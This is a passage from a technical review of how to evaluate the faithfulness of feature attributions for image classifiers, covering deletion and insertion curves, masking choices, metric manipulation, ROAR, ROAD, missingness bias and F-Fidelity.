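The predicted and true classes differ only when the model is wrong, but then the choice of which to track matters a lot. If the true class starts at a probability of 5%, the deletion curve can barely fall, so nearly every ranking gets the low area that would normally indicate a good one. The predicted class is the natural choice for explaining a decision, because faithfulness concerns what the model did. The true class is useful for finding the features that contributed to the error.

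Either way, the class has to stay fixed during the test. As Blücher and colleagues illustrate, if the tester instead records the highest probability of any class at each step, the curve can rise again late in the test because the altered image starts to look like something else, such as a checkerboard.

### How many steps

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and hiding them one at a time would take about 50,000 model runs per attribution, so testers hide them in batches. The RISE procedure, as Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, switches 224 pixels at a time for an image of this size, which gives 224 steps. *READ* (2026), a study of video models, uses 14 fractions from 1/16 to 14/16 and leaves out the endpoints 0 and 1.

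Coarse steps can hide real differences. Suppose one deletion curve falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 2% of pixels, and another takes 8%. The true areas are 0.01 and 0.04, but with steps of 10% both come out as 0.05. There is a simple limit on this error if the curve never rises. Within each step the curve lies between the two recorded outputs, so the trapezoid is wrong by at most half the drop times the width of the step. Adding up all $m$ steps gives

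$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{c_0 - c_m}{2m}$$

For a curve that falls from 1 to 0, the error can reach 0.05 with 10 steps and 0.005 with 100. Two similar curves usually have similar errors, so the difference between them is often more accurate than this. Still, some published differences are smaller than 0.005, including the 0.0012 between LeGrad and Transition Attention when masked areas are replaced with black.

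Møller and colleagues choose steps at random when they train their attribution method. The estimated area is correct on average, but for outputs between 0 and 1, their bound guarantees only that the error with 100 random steps stays below 0.15 about 98% of the time. That is accurate enough for training, where the errors average out over many images, but evenly spaced steps are better for a reported score.

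### Pixels, patches and segments

The unit of removal affects the ranking more directly. Suppose an attribution scores the four pixels in patch A +5, −4, +5 and −4, and scores each of the four pixels in patch B +1. A test that hides single pixels starts with the two +5 pixels in patch A. A test that hides whole patches, ranked by their average score, starts with patch B, because its average is 1 and patch A's is 0.5. Averaging discards the pattern within patch A, which helps if the pattern was noise and hurts if it was real.

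Removing single pixels tends to suit detailed maps, while removing patches tends to suit smooth ones. A 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map has one score for each 16 × 16 block of pixels in a standard image. If the tester removes single pixels, their order within a block depends on the software that enlarged the map, not on the network. Schinagl and colleagues credit their method's good results partly to locating important areas more precisely than patch-level methods do. A test with 16 × 16 patches would eliminate most of that advantage.

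Removing single pixels carries a different risk, since a few scattered changes can alter a network's output without removing much evidence. In a removal test on two networks, Samek and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but the fall then levelled off. They suspect that its early lead came partly from such adversarial effects, which they didn't see with occlusion or LRP.

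In the 40 setups of Blücher and colleagues, the number of patches best predicted which ranking a setup would produce. They sorted the setups by one design choice at a time and measured how well this grouped similar rankings. When the most influential features went first, the number of patches and the replacement both scored 0.57, and the network scored 0.23. When the least influential went first, the number of patches scored 0.53, the replacement 0.41 and the network 0.22. Sorting at random typically gave scores within 0.16 of zero. The replacement's scores are also inflated, because replacements have no natural order and the researchers used whichever order worked best.

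Masking can even have little or no effect if the unit is too small. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) filled each image segment with its own average colour and found that this hid less from the model as the segments became smaller. Small segments are already nearly uniform, and a segment of one pixel wouldn't change at all. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) concludes that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the choice of perturbation-based attribution method.

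Many methods score the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately, so the tester must also decide how to combine them into one score. If the scores are +3, −2 and −1, their sum is 0, which puts the pixel in the middle of the ranking, but the sum of their absolute values is 6, which may put it near the top. In video, the unit can be a whole frame, a patch within a frame, or a patch anywhere in the clip, and *READ* tests all three.

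### What the area leaves out

The area is a weighted average of the recorded outputs, so it doesn't depend on where along the axis they occur. A deletion curve that drops to 0.5 at once and stays there has an area of 0.5. So does one that stays at 1 until half the image is gone and then drops to 0, even though only the first attribution ranked something important at the top.

The area also does not reflect the size of the scores. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 give the same curve as scores of 3, 2 and 1. Walker and colleagues made a clean map look washed out by adding a constant to every score, and the standard tests gave the same result.

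They proposed Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), presented at the IJCAI conference in 2024, to bring the sizes back in. It compares two curves at each step $k$. The model response, $\text{MR}_k$, is the target probability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and adjusted so that it never falls during insertion. The density response, $\text{DR}_k$, is the share of the total absolute score that the restored pixels hold:

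$$\text{DR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i \le k}|A_i|}{\sum_i |A_i|}, \qquad \text{MAS}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \text{MR}_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \big|\text{MR}_k - \text{DR}_k\big|$$

For deletion, both curves run downwards and the penalty is added. On one photograph of a warplane, a noisy variant of Integrated Gradients scored higher than guided backpropagation on ordinary insertion (0.992 against 0.975). Its penalty was also larger (0.183 against 0.067), so it scored lower under MAS (0.809 against 0.908).

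The main experiments used a ResNet101 and a vision transformer on ImageNet and on satellite photographs. These are the ImageNet results for two of the questions. Agreement across images measures how consistently a test ranked three attributions over 5,000 images, where 1 is perfect. Agreement across replacements measures how similar its rankings stayed when the replacement values were switched to random ones.

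| Test | Network | Across images, standard | Across images, MAS | Across replacements, standard | Across replacements, MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | ResNet101 | 0.479 | 0.634 | 0.495 | 0.554 |
| Deletion | ResNet101 | 0.378 | 0.678 | 0.369 | 0.680 |
| Insertion | Transformer | 0.128 | 0.491 | 0.331 | 0.463 |
| Deletion | Transformer | 0.330 | 0.669 | 0.235 | 0.631 |

Walker and colleagues also report that MAS responds to added constants and noise, though for constants this follows directly from the formula. MAS is more consistent, but that doesn't show it is more accurate. On the ResNet101, it consistently ranked guided backpropagation first, even though that method's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. Part of the penalty also depends only on the attribution, so the score can more easily stay the same when the replacement changes.

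The penalty assumes that the output should grow in proportion to the scores. A perfect attribution therefore has no penalty when the output is additive and the contributions are positive, but a probability isn't additive. Suppose four features contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a logit lead, raising it from −5 to +5. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0, 0.27, 0.89, 0.99 and 1, while the density response is 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The attribution has a penalty of about 0.10 even though it is exactly right about the logit. A method that explains logits may therefore score worse than one that happens to match the probability curve.

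### Normalising, combining and averaging

Outputs on different images start and end at different heights, so some testers rescale each curve by its two endpoints:

$$\tilde{v}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\varnothing)}{v(D) - v(\varnothing)}$$

*Saliency-R1* (2026) does this for a model that describes images in words, using the average log-likelihood of the model's original answer as the output. It reports values at 5%, 15% and 30% of pixels instead of the area under the curve. Rescaling can't change which attribution scores best on a single image if the denominator is positive, because every attribution shares the same endpoints. But it changes how much each image counts in the average. If the output falls from 0.90 to 0.10 on one image and from 0.30 to 0.28 on another, a change of 0.01 counts 40 times as much on the second.

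Forcing the curve never to fall, as MAS does for insertion, is a more drastic adjustment. In the earlier four-feature example, the insertion curve was 0, 4, 6, 5, 2. Carrying the highest value forward changes it to 0, 4, 6, 6, 6, so the curve no longer shows that the last two features lower the output.

Many papers combine the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives the symmetric relevance gain if both tests use the same replacement. *READ* reports this difference but also plots both curves, which is sensible because different pairs of areas can have the same difference, such as 0.8 − 0.4 and 0.6 − 0.2. Walker and colleagues suggest that a small difference means the tests disagree, but it can also mean that the attribution did badly on both.

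Averaging the curves over images and then taking the area gives the same result as averaging the areas, provided every image uses the same steps. But the average curve can look unlike any of the individual curves. If the output drops abruptly from 1 to 0 on every image, but at a different point each time, the average falls smoothly. The tester also needs the area for each image to calculate a confidence interval. When two attributions are tested on the same images, the interval should be for the difference between their areas, since some images are harder than others for both.

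### Why a random ranking belongs in the table

A deletion score of 0.35 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking scores, since hiding any part of the input may lower the output. For this reason, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random masking to a comparison of attribution methods. Blücher and colleagues found that random rankings consistently beat established attribution methods when the harshest replacements were used for hidden features.

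The random ranking should use the same unit as the attributions, because scattered pixels and scattered patches damage an image differently. Even then, a smooth map may do better or worse than random just because it hides one compact region. *READ* therefore includes a ranking that starts from the centre of the frame. An attribution that can't beat this ranking may only reflect photographers' tendency to centre their subjects. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) plots its curves beside a random control, averaged over 200 images, so readers can see where along the axis any advantage arises.

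### The breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, from September 2026, varied several of these choices on one medical task. The data were 1,022 scans of single breasts from a public challenge, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The researchers split them by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their model treated each scan as a series of slices, using one transformer to process the slices and another to combine them. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly, so the choice between tracking the predicted class and the true class affected the other 43%. The researchers list this choice among those that matter, but they don't specify in the methods section which class the curves follow.

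The study compared seven attribution methods, recording the model's confidence at 5% steps. It varied the replacement, the part of the curve measured, the direction of the test, and whether the attribution was specific to one class. In the selected results below, all columns except the first use attention masking, and lower is better except for insertion.

| Method | Deletion, black | Deletion | Deletion, first 30% | Insertion | Deletion, not class-specific |
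|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.173 | 0.505 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 | 0.110 | 0.621 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.117 | 0.637 | 0.475 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.133 | 0.583 | 0.421 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.525 | 0.403 |

The choice of replacement most affected the gap between the attributions and the random ranking. With black, which the researchers set far below any intensity in the scans, the best method beat the random ranking by 0.009, and the two confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, it won by 0.176. The top two methods changed order, as mentioned in the previous section, but the gaps between them were at most 0.010, well within the uncertainty.

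When only the first 30% of the curve was measured, Gradient Attention Rollout came out ahead of Grad-CAM, again with overlapping intervals. HiResCAM also moved ahead of Grad-SAM, which had been slightly better over the full curve. Grad-CAM did better on insertion, where HiResCAM had a clearer lead over Grad-SAM.

Class-specificity mattered most for Grad-CAM. Some attention-based methods produce the same map for every class, so for comparison the researchers averaged the other methods' maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, while the two attention-based methods scored 0.407 and 0.413. The researchers conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from knowing the class. That is plausible, but the averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of dropping negative values, which may explain some of the difference.

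The paper's own tables give different deletion scores for a method called GMAR in what appears to be the same test with attention masking. The score is 0.412 in one table and 0.445 or 0.447 in another, and the order of GMAR and HiResCAM is reversed between the two tables.

### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

If reasonable settings give different winners, someone could pick the settings that suit their own method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) examined how far this could go in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They tested LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs. For each dataset they allowed three step sizes, three replacements (normal noise, uniform noise and a blur), and normalised or unnormalised scores, giving 18 combinations of settings that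 are all common in the literature. They scored each method by the area under the deletion curve.

On the digits, changing only the replacement from uniform noise to a blur changed the winner from the gradient (20.23, against 25.19 for LRP) to LRP (19.31, against 22.96 for the gradient). The researchers then searched for the combination that most favoured each method over the other two. On the chest X-rays, all three could win:

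| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Results on the other datasets were harder to manipulate. KernelSHAP never won on the digits, and the gradient won under every reported setting on the clothing and the ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet, though, the search could shrink the gradient's lead over KernelSHAP from 3.79 to 0.45, which could make a clear result look like a tie.

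A second experiment improved each method's score separately, for example from 129.61 to 41.48 for LRP on ImageNet. Some of this improvement may be only a change of scale, because the scores are so large that they must be sums over the steps, not averages. Doubling the number of pixels per step halves the number of terms and roughly halves the score, even if the curve stays the same. The change of scale doesn't affect comparisons within one setting, but it can make areas from different papers incomparable.

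As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every allowed setting and averaging the ranks. They call the result the Mean Resilience Rank. If $R_m(a)$ is the rank of method $m$ under setting $a$, counting from 0 for the lowest area, and there are $M$ methods and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of settings, then

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

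Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, where lower is better. Standard deviations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, so the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP means little. The ImageNet figures are puzzling because the gradient had the worst mean rank there, even though it ranked first under the original settings and all three manipulated ones. If LRP or KernelSHAP ranked first under other settings, a search designed to favour them should have found those settings.

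Averaging the ranks makes it harder to benefit from one convenient setting. But someone still has to choose the settings, and adding several similar ones that suit a method would improve its average. The researchers acknowledge this problem, as well as the computation required and the way a method's rank depends on which others it is compared with. A mean rank also gives equal weight to good settings and poor ones, such as a replacement under which no method beats random.

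### What to state so that others can repeat the test

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) is a good model. Its insertion and deletion tests track the target's softmax probability over 100 steps, including 0% and 100%. Both tests replace pixels with the dataset's mean colour, and the paper says which images that mean came from. It adds the signed scores of the three colour channels to get one score per pixel, and breaks ties by taking pixels row by row. For someone else to get the same numbers, a report needs to give:

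- the model and its exact weights, the preparation of the inputs, and the number of inputs and how the tester selected them;
- the settings of each attribution method, including its reference input and the output it explains;
- the recorded output, and whether it belongs to the predicted or the true class;
- the unit of removal, and how pixel or channel scores combine into a score for that unit;
- the treatment of negative scores and ties;
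- the replacement, with the kernel size as well as sigma for a blur, and the random seed for noise or a generator;
- the masking fractions, whether they include the endpoints, and where the test stops;
- the formula for the area, any rescaling, and whether higher or lower is better;
- the insertion and deletion scores separately, with the random ranking's score on the same inputs and confidence intervals for the differences between methods;
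- the other settings that the tester tried, and what they showed;
- the code, with version numbers for the libraries.

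## Masked inputs the model was never trained on

When the output falls after masking, the mask may have hidden information the model was using. The masked image may also be so unlike the training data that the model would have gone wrong whichever pixels were missing. The curve shows only the total fall, so a tester can't tell from it how much comes from each cause, even if the report lists every setting of the test.

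### Lost information and unfamiliar inputs

Let $f_c(x)$ be the model's probability for class $c$ on the intact image, and $f_c(\tilde{x})$ its probability on the masked one. Let $p(c \mid x_S)$ be the probability that an ideal observer, who knew exactly how images and classes go together, would give after seeing only the visible pixels $x_S$. Then

$$f_c(x) - f_c(\tilde{x}) = \underbrace{\big[f_c(x) - p(c \mid x_S)\big]}_{\text{information lost}} + \underbrace{\big[p(c \mid x_S) - f_c(\tilde{x})\big]}_{\text{error on an unfamiliar input}}$$

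The tester measures only the total fall in the network's confidence. Suppose a network gives "dog" 90% on the intact photograph and 20% on the masked one, while the visible pixels would still justify 85%. Only 5 points of the 70-point fall come from lost information, and the other 65 come from the network's response to an unfamiliar kind of image. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity* that a poor attribution can earn a good score because of this effect. In their experiments, an ordinary removal test sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

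The second term can be large even when the image looks normal. In the removal test from the review by Samek and colleagues, where Integrated Gradients did best at first, a simple inpainting algorithm filled the gaps to avoid visible damage. After the test replaced the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest in a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, the photograph lost most of its class score but still looked almost intact. The attribution had in effect produced an adversarial example, an image whose content clearly does not match the network's output.

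An attribution that highlights pixels whose replacement confuses the network may correctly identify pixels the network is sensitive to, but these need not be the ones that led it to answer "dog". Insertion tests have the same problem, since Picard and colleagues found that most of the insertion score comes from unfamiliar images.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second term can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% of masked ones. A new ResNet50, trained from scratch on masked photographs, classified 63.53% of the masked test images correctly. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 percentage points lost, so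 most of the drop had little to do with missing information.

Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. For each of these levels, train a new network from random weights on the modified training images.
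4. Record its accuracy on the modified test images.

A good attribution should make accuracy fall quickly. The new network was trained on many images with mean-coloured holes, so the holes themselves should no longer cause errors.

Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining in an experiment on artificial data. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label, and the experiment tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features on top. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the useful ones were left to remove.

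The main experiments used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 (food photographs). The popular gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation methods all did worse than a random ranking, on every dataset and at every level. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges and doesn't depend on the network. SmoothGrad did worse than the random ranking too. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

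Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining. The methods all scored within a narrow range, so this version was little use for choosing between them.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. Eighteen attribution variants, five levels, two directions and three datasets made 540 modified datasets, and training five networks on each took 2,700 runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs to compare eight methods. That was still too many for ImageNet, so it used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) chose CIFAR-10 for the same reason. For three of its methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

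### A retrained network is a different network

ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks trained on the masked inputs, but the attributions describe the original network. In the earlier example, a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, and ROAR removes it. The new network can then learn to recognise the dogs, which the first one had ignored, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful attribution gets a poor score.

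Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one under examination. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. If it doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information. Misleading cases like the husky gave Lundberg and colleagues a reason to leave retraining out of their benchmark.

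*GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well an attribution finds the dataset's key features. The equation above leads to the same conclusion, because retraining replaces $f$ with a model closer to the ideal observer, which shrinks the second term. The remainder mostly reflects the data, regardless of which features the original network used.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with an image of two pixels. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of the first pixel. In the example, some models rely on the first pixel and others on the second, and an attribution correctly identifies which one each model uses. When it ranks the second pixel first, ROAR removes that pixel and leaves the one that gives the label. A fixed map that always ranks the first pixel first makes ROAR remove the label every time, which is the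 best possible result, even though the map contains no information about any model.

### Class information in the shape of the mask

Retraining also creates a new problem. If an attribution outlines the object precisely, removing the top-ranked pixels leaves a hole with the object's shape. A network trained on thousands of such images can learn which shapes go with which classes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned that the positions of the missing pixels give a retrained network cues. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, by Rong, Leemann and colleagues, measured how strong these cues are.

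One experiment trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which record whether each pixel was removed but not its colour. For the best of the attributions, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. A retrained network could therefore do well in ROAR while learning almost nothing from the remaining pixels.

To analyse the leak, Rong and colleagues use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after its gaps have been filled. The accuracy of a well-trained network depends largely on $I(x';C)$, and this quantity splits into three parts:

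$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature part}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask part}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{correction}}$$

The feature part is what the image reveals about the class to someone who already knows the mask, and it is the only part a tester wants to measure. The mask part is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The correction subtracts what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image. If the hole is easy to spot, the image already shows the mask, so the correction is zero and the whole mask part ends up in the score.

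Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, with equal odds, and a good attribution removes the object completely. The visible pixels then contain no useful information, so the feature part is 0. The position of the hole gives the answer, so the mask part is 1 bit. With a plain grey fill, the correction is 0 and the total is 1 bit, so the retrained network can classify every image correctly. The attribution therefore gets the worst possible score, even though it found the object. With a fill indistinguishable from the background, the correction would be 1 bit and the total 0, so the network could only guess.

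In their tests on CIFAR-10, a small network learned to identify with almost no errors which pixels had received the mean colour, so the correction was close to zero in practice. This may partly explain the strange result that Integrated Gradients did worse than random in ROAR, because a mask from Integrated Gradients can reveal a great deal about the class, while a random mask reveals nothing.

### ROAD: a less visible fill and no retraining

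Since the leak depends on how easily a network can spot the hole, Rong and colleagues looked for a cheap fill that would be hard to spot. Their noisy linear imputation assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with twice as much weight on those directly beside, above and below it as on the diagonal ones:

$$x_p = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in N(p)} x_q + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in D(p)} x_q$$

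Here $N(p)$ contains the four direct neighbours of pixel $p$, and $D(p)$ the four diagonal ones. Each missing pixel gives one equation, in which any missing neighbours are also unknowns, and the computer solves all the equations together. The result is a smooth surface that meets the visible pixels around the hole. A little random noise then hides the exact averages, which a network could otherwise learn to detect. The small network made many more mistakes in identifying pixels filled in this way.

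Rong and colleagues' complete test, remove and debias (ROAD), uses this fill and skips the retraining. They compared rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. In the rank correlations below, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
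| Retraining against none, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining against none, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a fixed colour, the two removal orders produced unrelated rankings. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, for instance, came last of four methods in one order and first in the other. With the new fill the two orders mostly agreed, and retraining made little difference to the ranking. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of the 3,903 seconds that ROAR needed, or 0.9% of the time. (The paper's text says 0.7%.)

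CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.89, so filling masked pixels with averages works well there. In a large photograph, filling a wide hole this way leaves a smooth smear that a network might still detect. However, Rong and colleagues repeated the work on Food-101, training more than 1,000 networks, and report that the results support the same conclusions.

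A 2026 workshop version of the study by Song and colleagues shows that both ROAR and ROAD still favour smooth maps. They slightly blurred attribution maps, or replaced each score with the highest one nearby, and reran the tests. Neither operation uses the image or the network, so neither can add information about the network to the map. Yet blurring improved the mean ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the mean ROAD result in 78. Taking the highest nearby score improved the ROAR result in 74 and the ROAD result in 76. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had reported the same effect on a small scale, when smoothing its own method's maps brought that method level with the leaders in ROAR.

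These counts don't prove that the tests are unfair, because a blur can remove noise from a map and so improve the ranking, even though it adds no information. Comparing two random masks is cleaner, because neither contains any information about the network. On photographs of 200 bird species, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half of each image was removed as scattered random pixels, but only 28% when half was removed as a single random rectangle. Scattered pixels are easy to reconstruct from their neighbours, but a rectangle can remove the whole bird. A compact map therefore has an advantage in ROAR whether or not it is right. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth the maps are alongside the scores.

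### Missingness bias in convolutional networks

Without retraining, a network can mistake the pattern of masked patches for the subject of the picture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet50's predictions. As more patches were removed, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. With a quarter of the image masked, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original subject.

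The order of removal made surprisingly little difference, and the predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Jain and colleagues call the effect missingness bias. They also found it with several other convolutional networks, with other fill colours and with irregular segments instead of squares. Blurring reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The blur was mild enough that people could still roughly tell the class of a completely blurred photograph.

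They then checked how this affects a masking test. They computed explanations with LIME and removed the highest-ranked patches first. For each network, they used four explanations: its own, one from a network of the same design with different random starting weights, one from a network of a different design, and a random one. On the ResNet50, removing patches according to any of the four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test didn't distinguish the network's own explanation from a random one.

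### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

The same experiment on a vision transformer gave the expected order. The transformer's own explanation worked best, followed by its twin's, while the ResNet50's explanation and the random one changed few predictions.

The difference arises because a vision transformer can process an incomplete set of patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, which includes the patch's position, and the tester deletes the tokens of the hidden patches. The input then contains no grid of black squares that the network could misclassify as a crossword.

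This transformer had been trained only on complete images, so an incomplete set of tokens might be as unfamiliar to it as a black square. To check, Jain and colleagues retrained both kinds of network with a random half of the patches missing. The ResNet50's predictions became much steadier under masking, and the test could now pick out the ResNet50's own explanation. The transformer behaved almost as before, which suggests that it had not needed this training. Blacking out patches also disrupted transformers less than it did the ResNet50, though more than deleting their tokens did.

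Deleting tokens has two limits. A tester can't remove half a patch, so when a mask didn't line up with the patches, Jain and colleagues dropped every patch it touched. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the network could in principle still use the outline of the hole. Even so, the results of the 2026 breast MRI study agree with theirs, since its best attributions clearly beat a random ranking with attention masking but not with black patches.

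### Layer masking and the outline of the hole

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) describes an attempt to give convolutional networks a similar ability. A convolutional layer computes each of its outputs from a small window of inputs. When the window crosses the edge of a masked region, a black or grey fill creates a sharp boundary, and the layer responds to it as it would to a real edge.

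Their method, layer masking, passes the mask through the network along with the image. Before each convolution, it erases the masked region and then fills a narrow band just inside the region's edge with averages of the visible neighbours, so that no sharp boundary remains. An output counts as visible if any input in its window was visible. Near the end of the network, the layer that normally averages over the whole image averages over only the visible positions.

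For isolated pixels, this is close to what ROAD does. Every first-layer window that includes a single masked pixel also includes visible pixels, so the hole closes after that layer, and the method in effect fills the pixel from its neighbours.

The next table gives the area under a ResNet50's accuracy curve for three different orders of removing 16 × 16 patches. The ranking of patches by importance came from existing maps of which regions matter for each class.

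| Mask | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When removed patches were replaced with black or grey, removing patches at random hurt accuracy more than removing the most important ones first. A deletion test done this way would therefore rate a random ranking above an informed one. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black patches look like a maze, while important patches tend to lie together and leave one large hole. With layer masking, removing the most important patches first does more damage than removing patches at random, as it should.

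This is the opposite of the bias that Song and colleagues found. A network that has never seen masked images performs worst when the holes are scattered, while a retrained one performs worst when they are compact. Retraining may therefore replace one bias about the shape of a map with another.

A second experiment tested whether the network uses the outline of the mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi hid the main object in each photograph with a mask that exactly matched its outline. They then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The broken mask covers the same area in the same colour, but it no longer has the object's shape. If accuracy is nearly as high with the intact mask as with the broken one, the outline is probably helping the network.

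With black and grey masks, the gap between the two was smaller than with layer masking, especially for objects with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks. The mask's colour also contributed. Sunglasses are often black and obelisks often grey, so the network could mistake the mask for the object. Black masks also led the network to confuse a prairie grouse with a black grouse, and a bee-eater with a kite or vulture.

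The broken-mask comparison is imperfect because the broken mask leaves part of the object visible, and layer masking helps a network use whatever is visible. This alone would widen the gap, even if the outline had no more influence than before. The results for sunglasses and obelisks are more convincing than the average because those are the classes where the outline should matter most.

Some modern training procedures cover random parts of the images with grey. A ResNet50 trained this way coped well with large grey areas, but for some classes, including sunglasses, it still seemed to rely on the outline of the grey area. Training on random patches doesn't teach a network to ignore a grey shape that looks like sunglasses.

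### Fine-tuning on random masks

Fine-tuning the trained network on masked images takes less computation than ROAR. F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, fine-tunes a copy of the network on images with random pixels or patches removed, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of the input. The masks don't depend on any attribution, so the copy can't learn which outlines a particular method draws for each class. The same copy can be used to test all the attributions, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

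The test itself must then stay within the range of masks that the copy has seen. It takes the $s$ highest-ranked features of an input with $n$ features and removes a random selection of them. The share it removes is

$$\alpha = \min\!\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the share that the tester would like to remove. Suppose an image has 200 patches, $\beta$ is 10% and $\alpha_0$ is 50%. For the top 100 patches, the tester would like to remove 50, but the limit is 20. The test therefore removes a random 20 of the top 100, repeats this several times, and averages the fall in accuracy. A matching test removes random features from the rest of the ranking instead.

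The score can also indicate how many features matter. Suppose 30 patches are important and the attribution ranks them all at the top. As $s$ grows to 30, the test removes more important patches, so the score rises. Once $s$ exceeds 40, the test always removes 20 patches, but from a growing group that includes more unimportant ones, so the score falls. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result under idealised assumptions, including that the attribution ranks the features correctly.

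The F-Fidelity paper checks whether each test can recover a known order of quality among attributions. It creates that order by mixing more and more noise into a reasonable attribution, from 0% to 100% in six steps, on the assumption that each step makes it worse. R-Fidelity, an earlier method, removes a random part of the top-ranked features as F-Fidelity does, but without fine-tuning. The results below come from tests that remove important features from a ResNet's input, with signs reversed so that 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact opposite.

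| Images | Attribution | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
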